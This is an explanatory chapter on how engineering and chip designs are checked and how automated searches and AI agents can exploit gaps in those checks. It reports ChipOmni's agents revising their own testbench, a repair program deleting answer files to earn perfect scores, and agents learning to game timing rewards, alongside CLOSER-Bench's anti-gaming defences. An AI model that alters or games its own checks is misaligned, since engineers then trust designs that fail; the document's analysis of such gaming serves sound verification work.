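Design-rule checking tests whether the factory can make the shapes in a layout. The tool checks the GDSII file against the factory's rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. If the minimum gap is 50 nanometres and two wires are 45 nanometres apart, they might merge when the factory prints them, so the tool reports the violation and its location. Antenna rules limit how much metal may connect to a transistor's control terminal during manufacture, because the metal can collect enough charge to damage the transistor's insulating layer.

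Layout-versus-schematic checking tests whether the layout matches the netlist. The tool identifies transistors from how shapes overlap and traces the metal to find the connections. It builds a second netlist from these, compares it with the intended one, and reports any missing, extra or swapped connections.

The comparison with the netlist catches swapped wires, even if they obey every spacing rule, and the design-rule check catches wires that are connected correctly but run too close together. The faulty edge detector from an earlier section can pass both checks, because the factory can make its shapes, they match its netlist, and neither tool compares the layout with the customer's request. Chips made from a clean layout can still have manufacturing defects, so factories test the finished chips.

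### What ChipOmni's sign-off covered

AI agents can now take a small design through these layout checks by themselves. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of four cooperating agents that plan the work, run the tools, diagnose failures and record what they learn. The agents started with a written request for a simple RISC-V processor and worked without human intervention from then on. They extended the processor to a five-stage version with multiplication and division, added memory, a timer and connections for other devices, and produced a GDSII layout.

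The work took 16 sessions, in which ChipOmni resolved 12 recorded problems. In the final layout, it used OpenROAD to reduce design-rule violations from 82,385 to zero in seven rounds of routing. The chip has about 224,000 working cells (gates and similar small circuits) and covers 5.42 square millimetres.

| Check | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No violations; worst setup slack +23.92 ns, worst hold slack +0.111 ns | 25 MHz, nine corners |
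| Power | 63.7 milliwatts | Typical transistors, 25 °C, 1.8 volts; workload not stated |
| Voltage drop | 0.235 mV at worst, or 0.013% of the supply | Workload not stated |
| Design rules | No violations | Two separate tools |
| Layout versus schematic | No errors | One tool |
| Antenna rules | Passed | Not stated |

The timing target was easy to meet. A cycle at 25 MHz lasts 40 ns, so a slack of 23.92 ns means the slowest path takes about 16 ns. By that measure, the chip could run at about 62 MHz.

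The evidence that the processor does what the request asked is weaker. When tests of the processor's input and output pins kept failing, ChipOmni changed the testbench and the start-up program as well as the processor. The system that made the design was therefore also revising the test, though its changes may all have been correct. Wang and colleagues do not report comparing the finished processor with an outside model such as Spike. They have not had the chip manufactured, and they say it still needs testing in silicon.

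They call the result a completed physical sign-off, but they report no dynamic voltage-drop analysis and no checks of temperature, electromigration or transistor ageing. These omissions probably matter little for this chip. Even if the true voltage drop were 100 times the reported figure, it would be only 1.3% of the supply. With a thermal resistance of 50 °C per watt, the chip's 63.7 milliwatts would warm it by about 3 °C. Sapatnekar shows that the long-term tension in a power grid is closely related to its voltage drop, so such a small drop also makes electromigration there unlikely. Ageing would have to make the slowest path two and a half times slower before it missed its deadline. The hold slack is much smaller, however, and uneven ageing of the clock network could reduce it.

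A faster processor would not have these margins. VerCore, for instance, missed its requested clock rate even before anyone considered ageing. A team that checked such a design using only ChipOmni's list could send it to the factory without knowing whether it would overheat or how long it would last.

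## Simulating fields, analogue circuits and structures

Designers check amplifiers, antennas and brackets by solving the equations of physics, because the exact voltage, field or stress decides whether the product works. Most digital checks treat each wire as a 0 or a 1 and leave the exact voltage to other tools. Designers can rarely solve the physical equations exactly, so a program divides the object into small pieces, or time into small steps, and calculates an approximate answer.

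### How the solvers work

SPICE is a family of programs that simulate analogue circuits, in which voltages vary continuously. An engineer supplies a list of components and connections, a model of each transistor, and the input signals. The current flowing into each junction must equal the current flowing out, so the program searches for voltages that meet this condition at every junction at once.

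Suppose a 5-volt supply feeds a diode through a 1,000-ohm resistor, and the diode passes a current of 10^−14 × e^(V/0.025) amperes at V volts. The program might start with a guess of 0.7 volts. The resistor would then carry 4.3 milliamperes (mA) and the diode 14.5 mA, so the guess is too high. At 0.67 volts the currents are 4.33 and 4.36 mA, and a slightly lower voltage makes them equal.

For signals that change, the program repeats this calculation at short intervals. A capacitor charging through a resistor should reach 63.2% of the supply voltage after one time constant (the resistance times the capacitance). A simple stepping method gives 61.4% with 10 steps over that time, and 63.0% with 100. A pass means the circuit stays within its limits for the signals, temperature and transistor models in the simulation. The simulation leaves out anything missing from the component list, such as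 the capacitance between neighbouring wires.

At high radio frequencies, such omissions can ruin a design. A 30 GHz wave is only a centimetre long in air and shorter inside a chip, so a piece of metal can affect its neighbours without touching them. Electromagnetic solvers take the design's shapes and materials, divide the space into a mesh of small cells, and solve Maxwell's equations, which relate electric and magnetic fields to charges and currents. According to *Surrogate modeling of passive microwave circuits using recurrent neural networks*, these solvers capture effects that engineers can't evaluate by other methods, including coupling between parts and energy lost as radiation, but they need a lot of computation.

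The solver usually reports S-parameters, which describe how much of a wave entering one connection comes out at each of the others. An S-parameter of 0.9 means that the wave comes out with 90% of its amplitude and therefore 81% of its power.

Finite-element programs do a similar job for mechanical parts. The engineer enters the part's shape, the material's stiffness, the loads, and where the part is held in place. The program divides the part into small elements that behave like connected springs, then solves Ku = F, where F lists the forces, u the unknown movements of the elements' corners, and K the stiffness. The power-grid equation, GV = J, has the same form. From the movements, the program calculates the stress in each element, which the engineer compares with the material's strength. A part that passes is strong enough for the loads the engineer entered, but another load might still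 break it.

### Why a converged answer can still be wrong

Smaller elements usually give a more accurate answer but take longer to solve. An engineer can check whether a mesh is fine enough by halving the element size and running the program again.

Suppose a bracket bends by 100 micrometres in the first run, 106 in the second and 107.5 in the third, with the element size halved each time. The answer rises by 6 and then by a quarter as much, 1.5, as it does when the error is proportional to the square of the element size (second-order convergence). If the pattern continues, further halvings will add 0.375, then about 0.094, and so on, for a total of 0.5. The answer would then approach 108, so the three runs were off by about 8, 2 and 0.5.

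A mesh study can also show that the stress at some points has no finite value in the model. In the usual equations, the stress at a perfectly sharp inside corner is infinite, so the calculated stress keeps rising as the elements shrink. The engineer then has to model the small curve of a real corner.

A wrong material constant is harder to spot. Suppose the engineer entered a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, but the alloy's stiffness is only 180. The real bracket will bend by 120 micrometres. With the right constant, the three runs would have given about 111.1, 117.8 and 119.4 micrometres, and the second increase would again have been a quarter of the first. Refinement would not expose the mistake, because the results converge equally well with either constant.

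Engineers who simulate physical systems use "verification" to mean checking that a program solves its equations accurately, and "validation" to mean checking that the equations and data describe the real object well enough. Chip engineers use "verification" more broadly, for checking a design against its specification.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for verification and validation. ASME (2026) says they are meant to make simulation results "trustworthy, reproducible, and defensible". V&V 10 covers solid mechanics, and V&V 20 covers fluid flow and heat transfer (ASME, *Verification and Validation in Computations*). The current edition of V&V 10, ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2025), is meant to provide a common language, a conceptual framework and general guidance. A customer therefore can't judge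 how accurate a simulation is from a claim that it follows V&V 10.

Validation compares a simulation with a measurement, allowing for the uncertainty in both. Suppose a simulated bracket deflects 108 micrometres under load, and a team measures 120 on the real one, with an uncertainty of 3. In the simulation, the mesh adds an uncertainty of 0.5, and the supplier's stated variation in stiffness adds 4. If these three uncertainties are independent, they combine to √(3² + 0.5² + 4²), or about 5 micrometres. The difference of 12 micrometres is more than twice that, so the model or one of its inputs is probably wrong.

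A close match would have supported the model only for the quantity and load the team tested. This limits the use of validation for AI-generated designs, since a model validated on ordinary brackets may be less accurate for an unusual shape. An accurate model also doesn't guarantee a good part, since a validated simulation can correctly predict that a bracket will break. ASME notes in a guide to the life cycle of models that these standards concern a model's accuracy, not the requirements of the final application.

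Different versions or settings of a simulator may give inconsistent results, according to *EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025), a library of design problems with matching simulators. To repeat a simulation, a reviewer therefore needs the simulator's version and settings as well as the mesh and the material data.

### AI-shaped radio components

A wireless chip combines transistors with metal structures that carry, split and combine radio waves. Engineers normally choose a familiar shape for each structure, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions. In a December 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras instead used AI to generate the structures from a description of what they should do.

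In Princeton's own announcement, *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sullivan (2025) says work that used to take weeks now takes hours. Lead researcher Kaushik Sengupta describes the results as random-looking shapes that "humans cannot really understand" but that can outperform standard ones. He also says the AI makes faulty arrangements, which people still have to correct. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the generated designs did not work, but the chips the team manufactured outperformed existing ones.

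The speed comes from a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulator. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), an earlier paper on the same approach, used a neural network to predict the S-parameters of flat metal patterns on a chip. A search could then try many patterns without running the electromagnetic solver each time. One pattern became the output network of an amplifier that worked from 30 to 94 GHz. The amplifier delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts at 16% to 24.7% efficiency.

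In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) describe a similar method in enough detail to follow it from the first simulation to the final measurement. They designed a Doherty amplifier, in which one transistor works all the time and a second turns on when the signal is strong. This saves energy because modern radio signals are well below peak power most of the time. A metal structure called the combiner joins the two transistors' outputs and has to suit both transistors at low and high power.

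The combiner is a square of circuit board divided into a grid of 15 by 15 pixels, each either metal or bare. This allows 2^225 patterns, or about 5 × 10^67. The work had six stages:

1. Simulations of the transistors showed what S-parameters the combiner needed.
2. An electromagnetic solver simulated 77,000 random patterns. Each took about 24 seconds, and the whole set took about 129 hours with four running at a time.
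3. A neural network learned to predict the S-parameters from the pattern. Its average error was 0.068, on values that can range from −1 to 1.
4. A genetic algorithm kept the ten best of 4,000 patterns, filled the next generation by mixing rows of good patterns and flipping random pixels, and added some new random patterns. It repeated this up to 240 times.
5. The solver simulated the two winning patterns.
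6. The team simulated both complete amplifiers, then built and measured them.

The search could involve up to 960,000 predictions. At 24 seconds each, with four running at a time, the solver would have needed about 67 days to make them. Zhou and colleagues report that the network and the solver agreed reasonably well on the winning patterns, but less well for small S-parameters. An error of 0.068 matters much more for an S-parameter of 0.1 than for one of 0.9.

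| At 2.75 GHz | Simulated, both amplifiers | Measured, first amplifier | Measured, second amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at peak power | over 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Efficiency at an eighth of peak power | over 60% | 55% | 51% or 52% (the article gives both) |
| Peak output power | over 26.3 watts | 25.7 watts | 30.2 watts |

Both amplifiers work well, and Zhou and colleagues rank them among the most efficient of their kind at low power. The shortfall in efficiency still matters for cooling. At 60% efficiency, an amplifier gives off 0.67 watts of heat for every watt it transmits, and at 51% it gives off 0.96 watts, or 44% more. The simulated efficiencies came from the full solver, so the gap must come from something other than the surrogate, such as the transistor models, the circuit board, the assembly or the measurement.

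### What people don't understand about the shapes

Designers can find shapes like these without a neural network. Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California use a program that starts with a simple shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes pixels of metal at random on up to seven layers. In *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, an article from their university, Gruet (2026) explains that the program runs a full simulation after each change and undoes any change that doesn't improve performance. The researchers calculated that generating enough training data for a learned model would take decades. Tower Semiconductor manufactured their chips using standard processes, and the amplifiers exceeded 30% efficiency. Neither researcher can explain why the shapes work so well.

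Maxwell's equations apply to these random-looking shapes just as they do to a spiral, and a solver can calculate the field and current at every point. But people lack a short explanation of what each part is for, which would let an engineer predict the effect of a change without running the solver.

Engineers can answer many practical questions without such an explanation. In the 15-by-15 combiner, for example, they could flip each of the 225 pixels in turn and simulate the result each time. This would take about 23 minutes with four simulations running at a time, and would show which pixels matter most. Trying all 25,200 pairs of pixels would take about 42 hours. Both experiments would help a team decide how precisely to manufacture the part, though neither would yield a general design rule.

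The missing explanation makes mistakes in the simulation setup harder to catch. An engineer can estimate the behaviour of a spiral from a formula, and if the solver's answer is ten times larger, she knows to check the setup. She has no such formula for a random-looking pattern, so a wrong layer thickness in the solver's input could go unnoticed until somebody measured the part. Running a second solver would help only if another person entered the materials and dimensions from the original documents.

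### Why a search finds the surrogate's errors

A surrogate's prediction is the true score plus an error, so a search for the highest prediction favours both good designs and designs whose scores the surrogate overestimates.

Suppose a search compares 1,000 designs. Their true scores follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 2, and the surrogate's errors are independent, average zero and have the same standard deviation. The design with the highest prediction typically has a predicted score of about 109 and a true score a little under 105. It is a good design, but about half of its predicted improvement over the average is error.

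If the engineers run the full solver on the 20 designs with the highest predictions and keep the best, its true score will typically be about 106. The best of all 1,000 would score only slightly higher, at about 106.5. The recheck takes 20 simulations instead of 1,000, and the engineers get a better design and an accurate score for it.

Real surrogates can fail much more badly, because their errors tend to grow as designs become less like the training data. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for designing tiny coils for radio chips, calls the result an "optimization illusion". The surrogate predicts that a design meets its target almost perfectly, but in electromagnetic simulation the design misses by a wide margin. In one of the paper's illustrations, the simulated curve has a similar shape to the predicted one, but its peak is shifted enough to miss the target.

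This can happen even if the surrogate did well on designs held back for testing. Those designs usually come from the same source as the training data, which contains few examples of the exceptional designs a search is meant to find. Zhou and colleagues trained their network on random patterns, and hardly any random pattern makes a good combiner.

*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) describes the same risk for an AI that designs laser pulses for fusion experiments. It also gives a limit: a design's predicted distance from its target can differ from the real distance by at most the surrogate's error for that design. This is reassuring only if that error is small, which a low average error over other designs doesn't guarantee. Running the full simulation on the chosen design shows how large the error is.

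The solver can also take part earlier:

- Song and colleagues improve the training data before the search. Their program picks designs whose predicted performance is furthest from anything in the data, simulates them and adds the results.
- *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) alternates between the surrogate and the simulator, and reports that this reaches the same quality in much less time than using the simulator alone.
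- In *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), the surrogate suggests changes to a shape and the solver chooses among them. The surrogate may correctly identify which feature to change but be wrong about whether to increase or decrease it.

A recheck exposes designs that the surrogate overrated, but engineers never simulate the good designs that it underrated, so they may miss the best one. The recheck can also repeat errors in the training data. *CANTO* (2026) optimised vehicle-like shapes with a surrogate trained on 400 airflow simulations, then simulated the resulting shapes on a mesh of about 22 million cells, as fine as the one used for the training data. Using equally fine meshes is the right way to test the surrogate, but if the mesh is too coarse for an unusual shape, the surrogate and the recheck may both be wrong in the same direction. A mesh study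 on the final shape would reveal this.

A search that runs the full solver at every step avoids the errors of a surrogate model, but it can still exploit weaknesses in the solver's mesh or settings. Testing on real hardware doesn't remove the problem either, because a circuit evolved on one physical chip can come to depend on that chip's quirks.

The winning design may also work only if the factory reproduces it exactly. Researchers at Harvard and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light therefore included manufacturing variations and a minimum feature size in their search. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* reports that they built and tested components that split, sort and reflect light on a chip, each about 500 times smaller than conventional ones. The mirrors reflect up to 98.5% of the light. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering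 Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* likewise reports that the college's AI-designed microwave devices tolerate small manufacturing variations.

### How well language models design for simulators

Programs shape radio components by searching through thousands of candidates. A language model can instead propose a design directly, as an engineer would, for a simulator to test. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark that measures how often such designs work.

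The benchmark has 101 tasks in nine fields. For each, the model receives a written description of the goals and limits, and submits parameters or code in a fixed format. A script written for that task then runs tests, such as a SPICE simulation or a finite-element analysis, and gives a score out of 100 and an overall pass or fail. Each task also has a reference design that meets every requirement, which shows that a solution exists. Faculty experts in each field reviewed the tasks.

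Guo and colleagues tested 12 models or settings and gave each three attempts per task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, 34.4%. The table compares o3's results with the best result in each field.

| Field | Tasks | o3 | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue chip design | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Control systems | 18 | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 20.5% | 47.2% |
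| Mechanical systems | 7 | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Operating systems | 8 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Robotics | 10 | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Structures | 13 | 30.8% | 50.0% |

The best result for control systems came from a DeepSeek model that attempted only the tasks without images, so that result isn't strictly comparable with the others. Several fields have so few tasks that one more success would change the percentage considerably. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

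The models were often inconsistent. Even OpenAI's o1, the most consistent, passed all three attempts on 62% of the tasks it passed at least once.

Feedback helped a great deal. On a subset of 71 tasks, Guo and colleagues showed four models their previous designs, scores and simulation logs, and o3's pass rate rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. The feedback came from the same tests that decided the final result, as with NVIDIA's HORIZON agent. The models still failed the analogue chip tasks after ten rounds.

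Guo and colleagues also examined the failures of three models by hand. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints made up roughly 55% to 67% of the errors. Another 25% to 30% came from applying a textbook solution that didn't fit the task, or from inventing equations or parameters. Arithmetic mistakes accounted for no more than 9%.

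## When a design is optimised against its own check

A check run once on a finished design only evaluates it. If a program runs the same check thousands of times and keeps the designs that score best, the check also shapes the design. The program keeps good ideas, but it also keeps changes that raise the score only because of a gap in the check. Even a program that makes random changes will do this, so no intent to cheat is needed.

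### A circuit that used one chip's physics

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a program design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The chip, described in his paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, was an FPGA with 4,096 configurable cells, of which he used a 10-by-10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell in that corner did and how it connected to its neighbours.

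The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock to time the signals and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while the signals repeated every millisecond or every tenth of a millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The program started with 50 random bit strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two frequencies. It then kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, mostly from the better scorers, with about three random changes in each. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson let the program run to generation 5,000. The full run took two to three weeks,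 with about 250,000 tests of five seconds each.

A circuit that simply connected the input to the output was useless, but it initially scored above zero because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson recalibrated the score to give them zero.

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and watched for any loss of performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no wired path to the output. One had an output that was connected to nothing, yet fixing its value severely reduced the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. An ordinary logic simulation would have shown them having no effect on the output, because it models only the wired connections.

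When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected a second chip to cause trouble too but did not try one in this experiment. The circuit worked across the 10 °C range the chip had experienced during the search, and began to make errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C.

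The score required only that the circuit separate two tones on that part of that chip at roughly that temperature, and the circuit did so. Thompson saw its use of the chip's physics as an advantage, because the circuit needed very few parts. To make such circuits practical, he planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would also have to find circuits that worked across those conditions.

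### A braking system with no force

A search in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors in the same way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary program to develop software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

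Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he checked the simulator. When the force on the hook became too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero. A 16-bit number, for example, can hold values from 0 to 65,535, so a force of 65,536 is stored as 0. The program had found settings that produced an enormous force, which the simulator recorded as zero.

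An engineer could have used that simulator for years without encountering the error, because no engineer would propose such a violent stop. An automated search, however, can propose designs that no engineer would. Suppose one random candidate in a million solves a problem, while one in 10,000 fails to solve it but passes the check because of a gap in the check. About 100 wrong designs then pass for every correct one, so a search that stops at the first pass will return a wrong design 99% of the time. The same check might be adequate for a human engineer, who hardly ever proposes wrong designs that fall into the gap.

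Fixing one flaw in a check may only lead the search to another. William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law. At that point they gave up the collaboration.

The test files are also part of the check. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that scored each candidate by comparing its output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that candidate and to all the others.

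Unlike these programs, a language model may well have some idea of what its designer wants, and it can also read a test script and work out what the script doesn't check. A reviewer usually can't tell from the design alone whether an agent exploited a gap deliberately or by chance, but the remedy in either case is a check that the exploit fails.

### Google's chip placement

An optimiser can also go wrong when its score has no bugs but only approximates the goal. Chip designers must place macros, large ready-made blocks such as memories, before a layout tool places the smaller gates. Finding out a placement's timing and power takes much more layout work, which can take hours or days, so a search through thousands of placements needs a quick estimate.

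In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns to place macros by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. AlphaChip's reward combined estimates of total wire length, wire crowding and cell density. The team reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers in power, performance and area. For this comparison, they ran the finished placements through a commercial layout tool instead of relying on the reward's estimates.

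The estimate can mislead because it adds up the lengths of all the wires, while the clock rate depends on the slowest path. Suppose a new placement shortens 1,000 wires by 0.1 millimetres each and lengthens one by 1 millimetre. The total falls by 99 millimetres, so the score improves. But if the longer wire adds 100 picoseconds to a path that had only 16 to spare, the signal arrives 84 picoseconds late.

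Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's published code in 2023. In most of their comparisons, simulated annealing, an older search method, got better estimated scores than Google's code, and a commercial tool generally did better than Google's code after routing. They also ran a set of placements of one processor through the full layout flow and found that the estimated scores predicted final timing and power poorly.

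Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that this was not a fair test of their method. They said the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other designs, had used 26 parallel processes to gather experience where Google had used 512, had used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and had stopped the training too early. The test designs also used older manufacturing processes. The critics answered the first point by citing Google's notes on the code, in which Google had reported comparable results on one design without the earlier training.

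The two sides disagree less about the estimate than the tone of their dispute suggests. Goldie and her co-authors argued that in the San Diego data the estimate has a weak but positive correlation with every final measure except cell area. They also objected that the critics had left out placements with poor estimated scores. That objection is reasonable, because removing the worst cases usually weakens a correlation. But a search spends most of its effort among placements with good scores and has to choose its winner from them, and an estimate that helps reject bad placements can still be nearly useless for ranking good ones.

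Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPU chips. For Trillium, it reported that the system placed 25 blocks with wires 6.2% shorter on average than those of its human designers. This is evidence that Google finds the system useful, but wire length is one of the quantities the system optimises, so the figure is little evidence of better timing or power. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the TPU designs are secret. *Nature* reviewed the paper after complaints and let it stand, with an addendum. Whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives is still disputed. Either way, engineers can work around the problem with the estimate by taking several of the best-scoring placements through the full layout flow and choosing among them on final timing and power. They use the same remedy when a surrogate model overrates its top-scoring designs.

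### Tool verdicts as training reward

A layout tool's results can guide decisions during design as well as the choice among finished designs. In the workflow that Siemens and NVIDIA announced on 26 July 2026, agents check their decisions against Siemens's simulators and timing tools at every step. Siemens says the agents also learn from each project, for which it uses NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's open library for training and testing agents.

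In NeMo Gym, an agent works in an environment that contains a task, tools and a function that evaluates the result. *Resources Server*, a page of NVIDIA's documentation for the library, explains that this function returns a reward signal for training. In the sample code, the reward is 1 if the outcome matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. A developer could use a timing tool's result in the same way, with a reward of 1 for a design with no timing violations.

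Siemens has not said that it trains language models like this. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) describes a narrower use, where NeMo Gym helps to optimise the agents' skill files and connections to tools. Skill files are written instructions, so the agent can improve without any change to the model. But a process that rewrites instructions to earn better verdicts can exploit a gap in the check just as well as one that adjusts a model.

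In Siemens's example, an engineer asks the agent to measure every gate in the library that timing tools rely on, at all the required corners, and to fix any problems, then leaves it running overnight. Siemens says the whole job takes days instead of weeks. It also claims that its choice of models cuts token costs (the cost of running the models) by a factor of 5 to 10, and that NeMo Gym saves another 25%, which together would make a factor of about 7 to 13. NVIDIA (2026) claims a factor of more than 10 for the same product, which matches only the upper part of that range. Neither company describes the designs or the baseline behind these figures.

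A tool's verdict is a good training signal because it is the same every time, costs far less than an engineer's review, and doesn't depend on how convincingly the agent explains its work. According to its documentation, NeMo Gym also lets developers use a second language model as the judge, but that model could share the first one's misunderstandings. An agent trained on timing results should also get better at predicting which circuits are slow, which Verkor's agent is weak at.

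The agent may learn to produce designs that the tool wrongly accepts. Suppose a gate really takes 40 picoseconds, but the library lists it at 10. An engineer who doesn't know about the error might use the gate once on a path, and the timing report would understate the delay by 30 picoseconds. An agent rewarded for short delays would learn to use this gate often. If it used ten in a row, the report would show 100 picoseconds instead of 400, and the design would pass the timing check by a wide margin but fail once manufactured. If training has reinforced this choice, the agent will repeat it in every design that uses the library. A missing timing constraint could have a similar effect, because an agent can earn the reward by moving slow logic onto a path that has no deadline.

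Hertz argues that designers can catch bad library entries by checking continuously, now that faster processors have made this practical. But what a team checks against matters more than how often it checks, because a timing tool that uses a faulty library will give the same wrong answer every time. To find the error, someone has to simulate the gate again, preferably with a different simulator and the factory's original transistor models. A team that trains agents on one tool's output would also do well to reserve a second tool for testing the results.

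### How CLOSER-Bench protects its tests

CLOSER-Bench, a benchmark from July 2026, has some of the most thorough published defences against an agent that optimises for the test. Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built it to see whether agents can carry a design through several stages when a problem at a late stage may require changing an earlier one.

They plan to turn one design into three tasks. In the first, an agent writes RTL from a specification. In the second, it starts with RTL that works but misses its physical targets, and produces a layout. In the third, it goes from specification to layout. All three share the same hidden objective, so comparing them shows how much worse the agent does when it has to manage the stages itself. The agent also has a limited budget, which at the lowest level allows 40 simulations, 10 syntheses and 3 full place-and-route attempts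 in four hours.

A design that fails any required check scores zero, however fast or small it is. The checks include simulation, equivalence, timing and the layout rules. A design that passes loses points for each target it misses, in proportion to how far it misses. If area carries half the weight and a design is 20% too large, it scores about 0.91 instead of 1. A design earns nothing for beating a target, so extra speed can't make up for excess area.

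The evaluation software has several protections against gaming:

- It rebuilds the design from the agent's source files with untouched scripts, so an altered tool setting has no effect on the score.
- It tests the design under conditions that the agent has not seen, including different data widths, traffic patterns, corners and starting points for the layout.
- It locks the testbenches, reference models, tool scripts and ready-built programs, which rules out the trick of deleting the answer files.
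- It looks for paths without a timing constraint, so an agent can't hide a slow path by removing its deadline.
- When the task is to write a testbench, a faulty circuit that fails to build still counts in the total. Otherwise the agent's percentage could rise because there were fewer faults to find.

Most of this is still a plan for the main benchmark. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the paper, their shared design, a signal-processing accelerator, had reached only an early stage of routing. The final checks were unfinished, and they had not run any agent on the three linked tasks. They report only a pilot of ten separate tasks, which they present as a test of the software, not a ranking of models.

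The most informative result comes from two tasks on the same circuit, a converter that passes data from a 64-bit connection to a 128-bit one. In the repair task, the agents had to fix two defects that misplaced bytes. In the verification task, they could edit only a testbench, which had to accept the correct converter and detect 17 hidden faults.

| Agent and model | Successful repairs | Testbench result | Time on the testbench |
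|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 2 of 2 | caught 17 of 17 faults | 10.6 minutes |
| OpenCode, Big-Pickle | 2 of 2 | caught 1 of 17 | 28.7 minutes |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 2 of 2 | rejected the correct converter, so scored 0 | 26.7 minutes |

All three agents could repair the circuit, but only one wrote a test that would have caught faults in someone else's version of it. A company that judged the agents by their repairs would not have known that the other two wrote nearly worthless tests.

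However, the evidence is very thin, because each agent made only two attempts at the repair and one at the testbench. An agent that writes a perfect testbench only half the time has an even chance of looking perfect in a single trial. The faults were also planted by hand in one circuit, and real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch.

One of the other tasks scored agents on line coverage, with full marks at 85%, and Codex reached 88.7%. Coverage doesn't measure fault detection, so Zhou and colleagues say the task still needs planted faults or formal checks. Several tasks were too easy to separate good agents from poor ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a hidden test should change the conditions and not just the random numbers, because new numbers from the same generator leave the same cases untested.

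### How a held-back test wears out

An agent can't write special cases for inputs it has never seen, so a design that passes a hidden test probably also handles other inputs of the same kind. Passing a public test doesn't show this. But a test stays hidden only as long as the agent learns nothing about its results.

*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that wrote RTL directly with agents that wrote C++ and let a compiler turn it into RTL. Each agent received one public set of inputs to test with. A hidden testbench contained more varied inputs and special cases, and the team extended it until it exercised every branch of the C++ reference program. The designs that came from C++ ran 2.3 times as fast on average, though the team ran each experiment only once.

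The agents had up to five rounds, and the prompt for each round included the results of the previous three. These results included whether the design had passed the hidden testbench, but not the testbench's inputs. Ding and colleagues had good reason to share the outcome, since an agent can't correct a failure it doesn't know about. With at most five rounds, the damage is probably small, but the final test was no longer independent of the process that produced the design.

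The effect of retries is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an agent faces 200 tasks and always produces a correct design on 100 of them and a wrong one on the other 100. The hidden test accepts every correct design, but each wrong submission also has an independent 10% chance of passing. The agent resubmits until it passes or runs out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Correct designs that pass | Wrong designs that pass | Share of passing designs that are wrong |
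|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 100 | 41 | 29% |
| 20 | 100 | 88 | 47% |

Every row uses the same test and assumes that the agent tries again after a failure without learning from it. Real attempts resemble one another, so the number of wrong designs that pass would usually grow more slowly. But real agents do learn from failures. An error message that names the input and the expected output reveals far more than "fail", and lets the agent handle that one input correctly without fixing the underlying mistake. People also make a test less reliable by responding to its results, as Bhadra did when he revised ten of his testbenches after seeing their scores.

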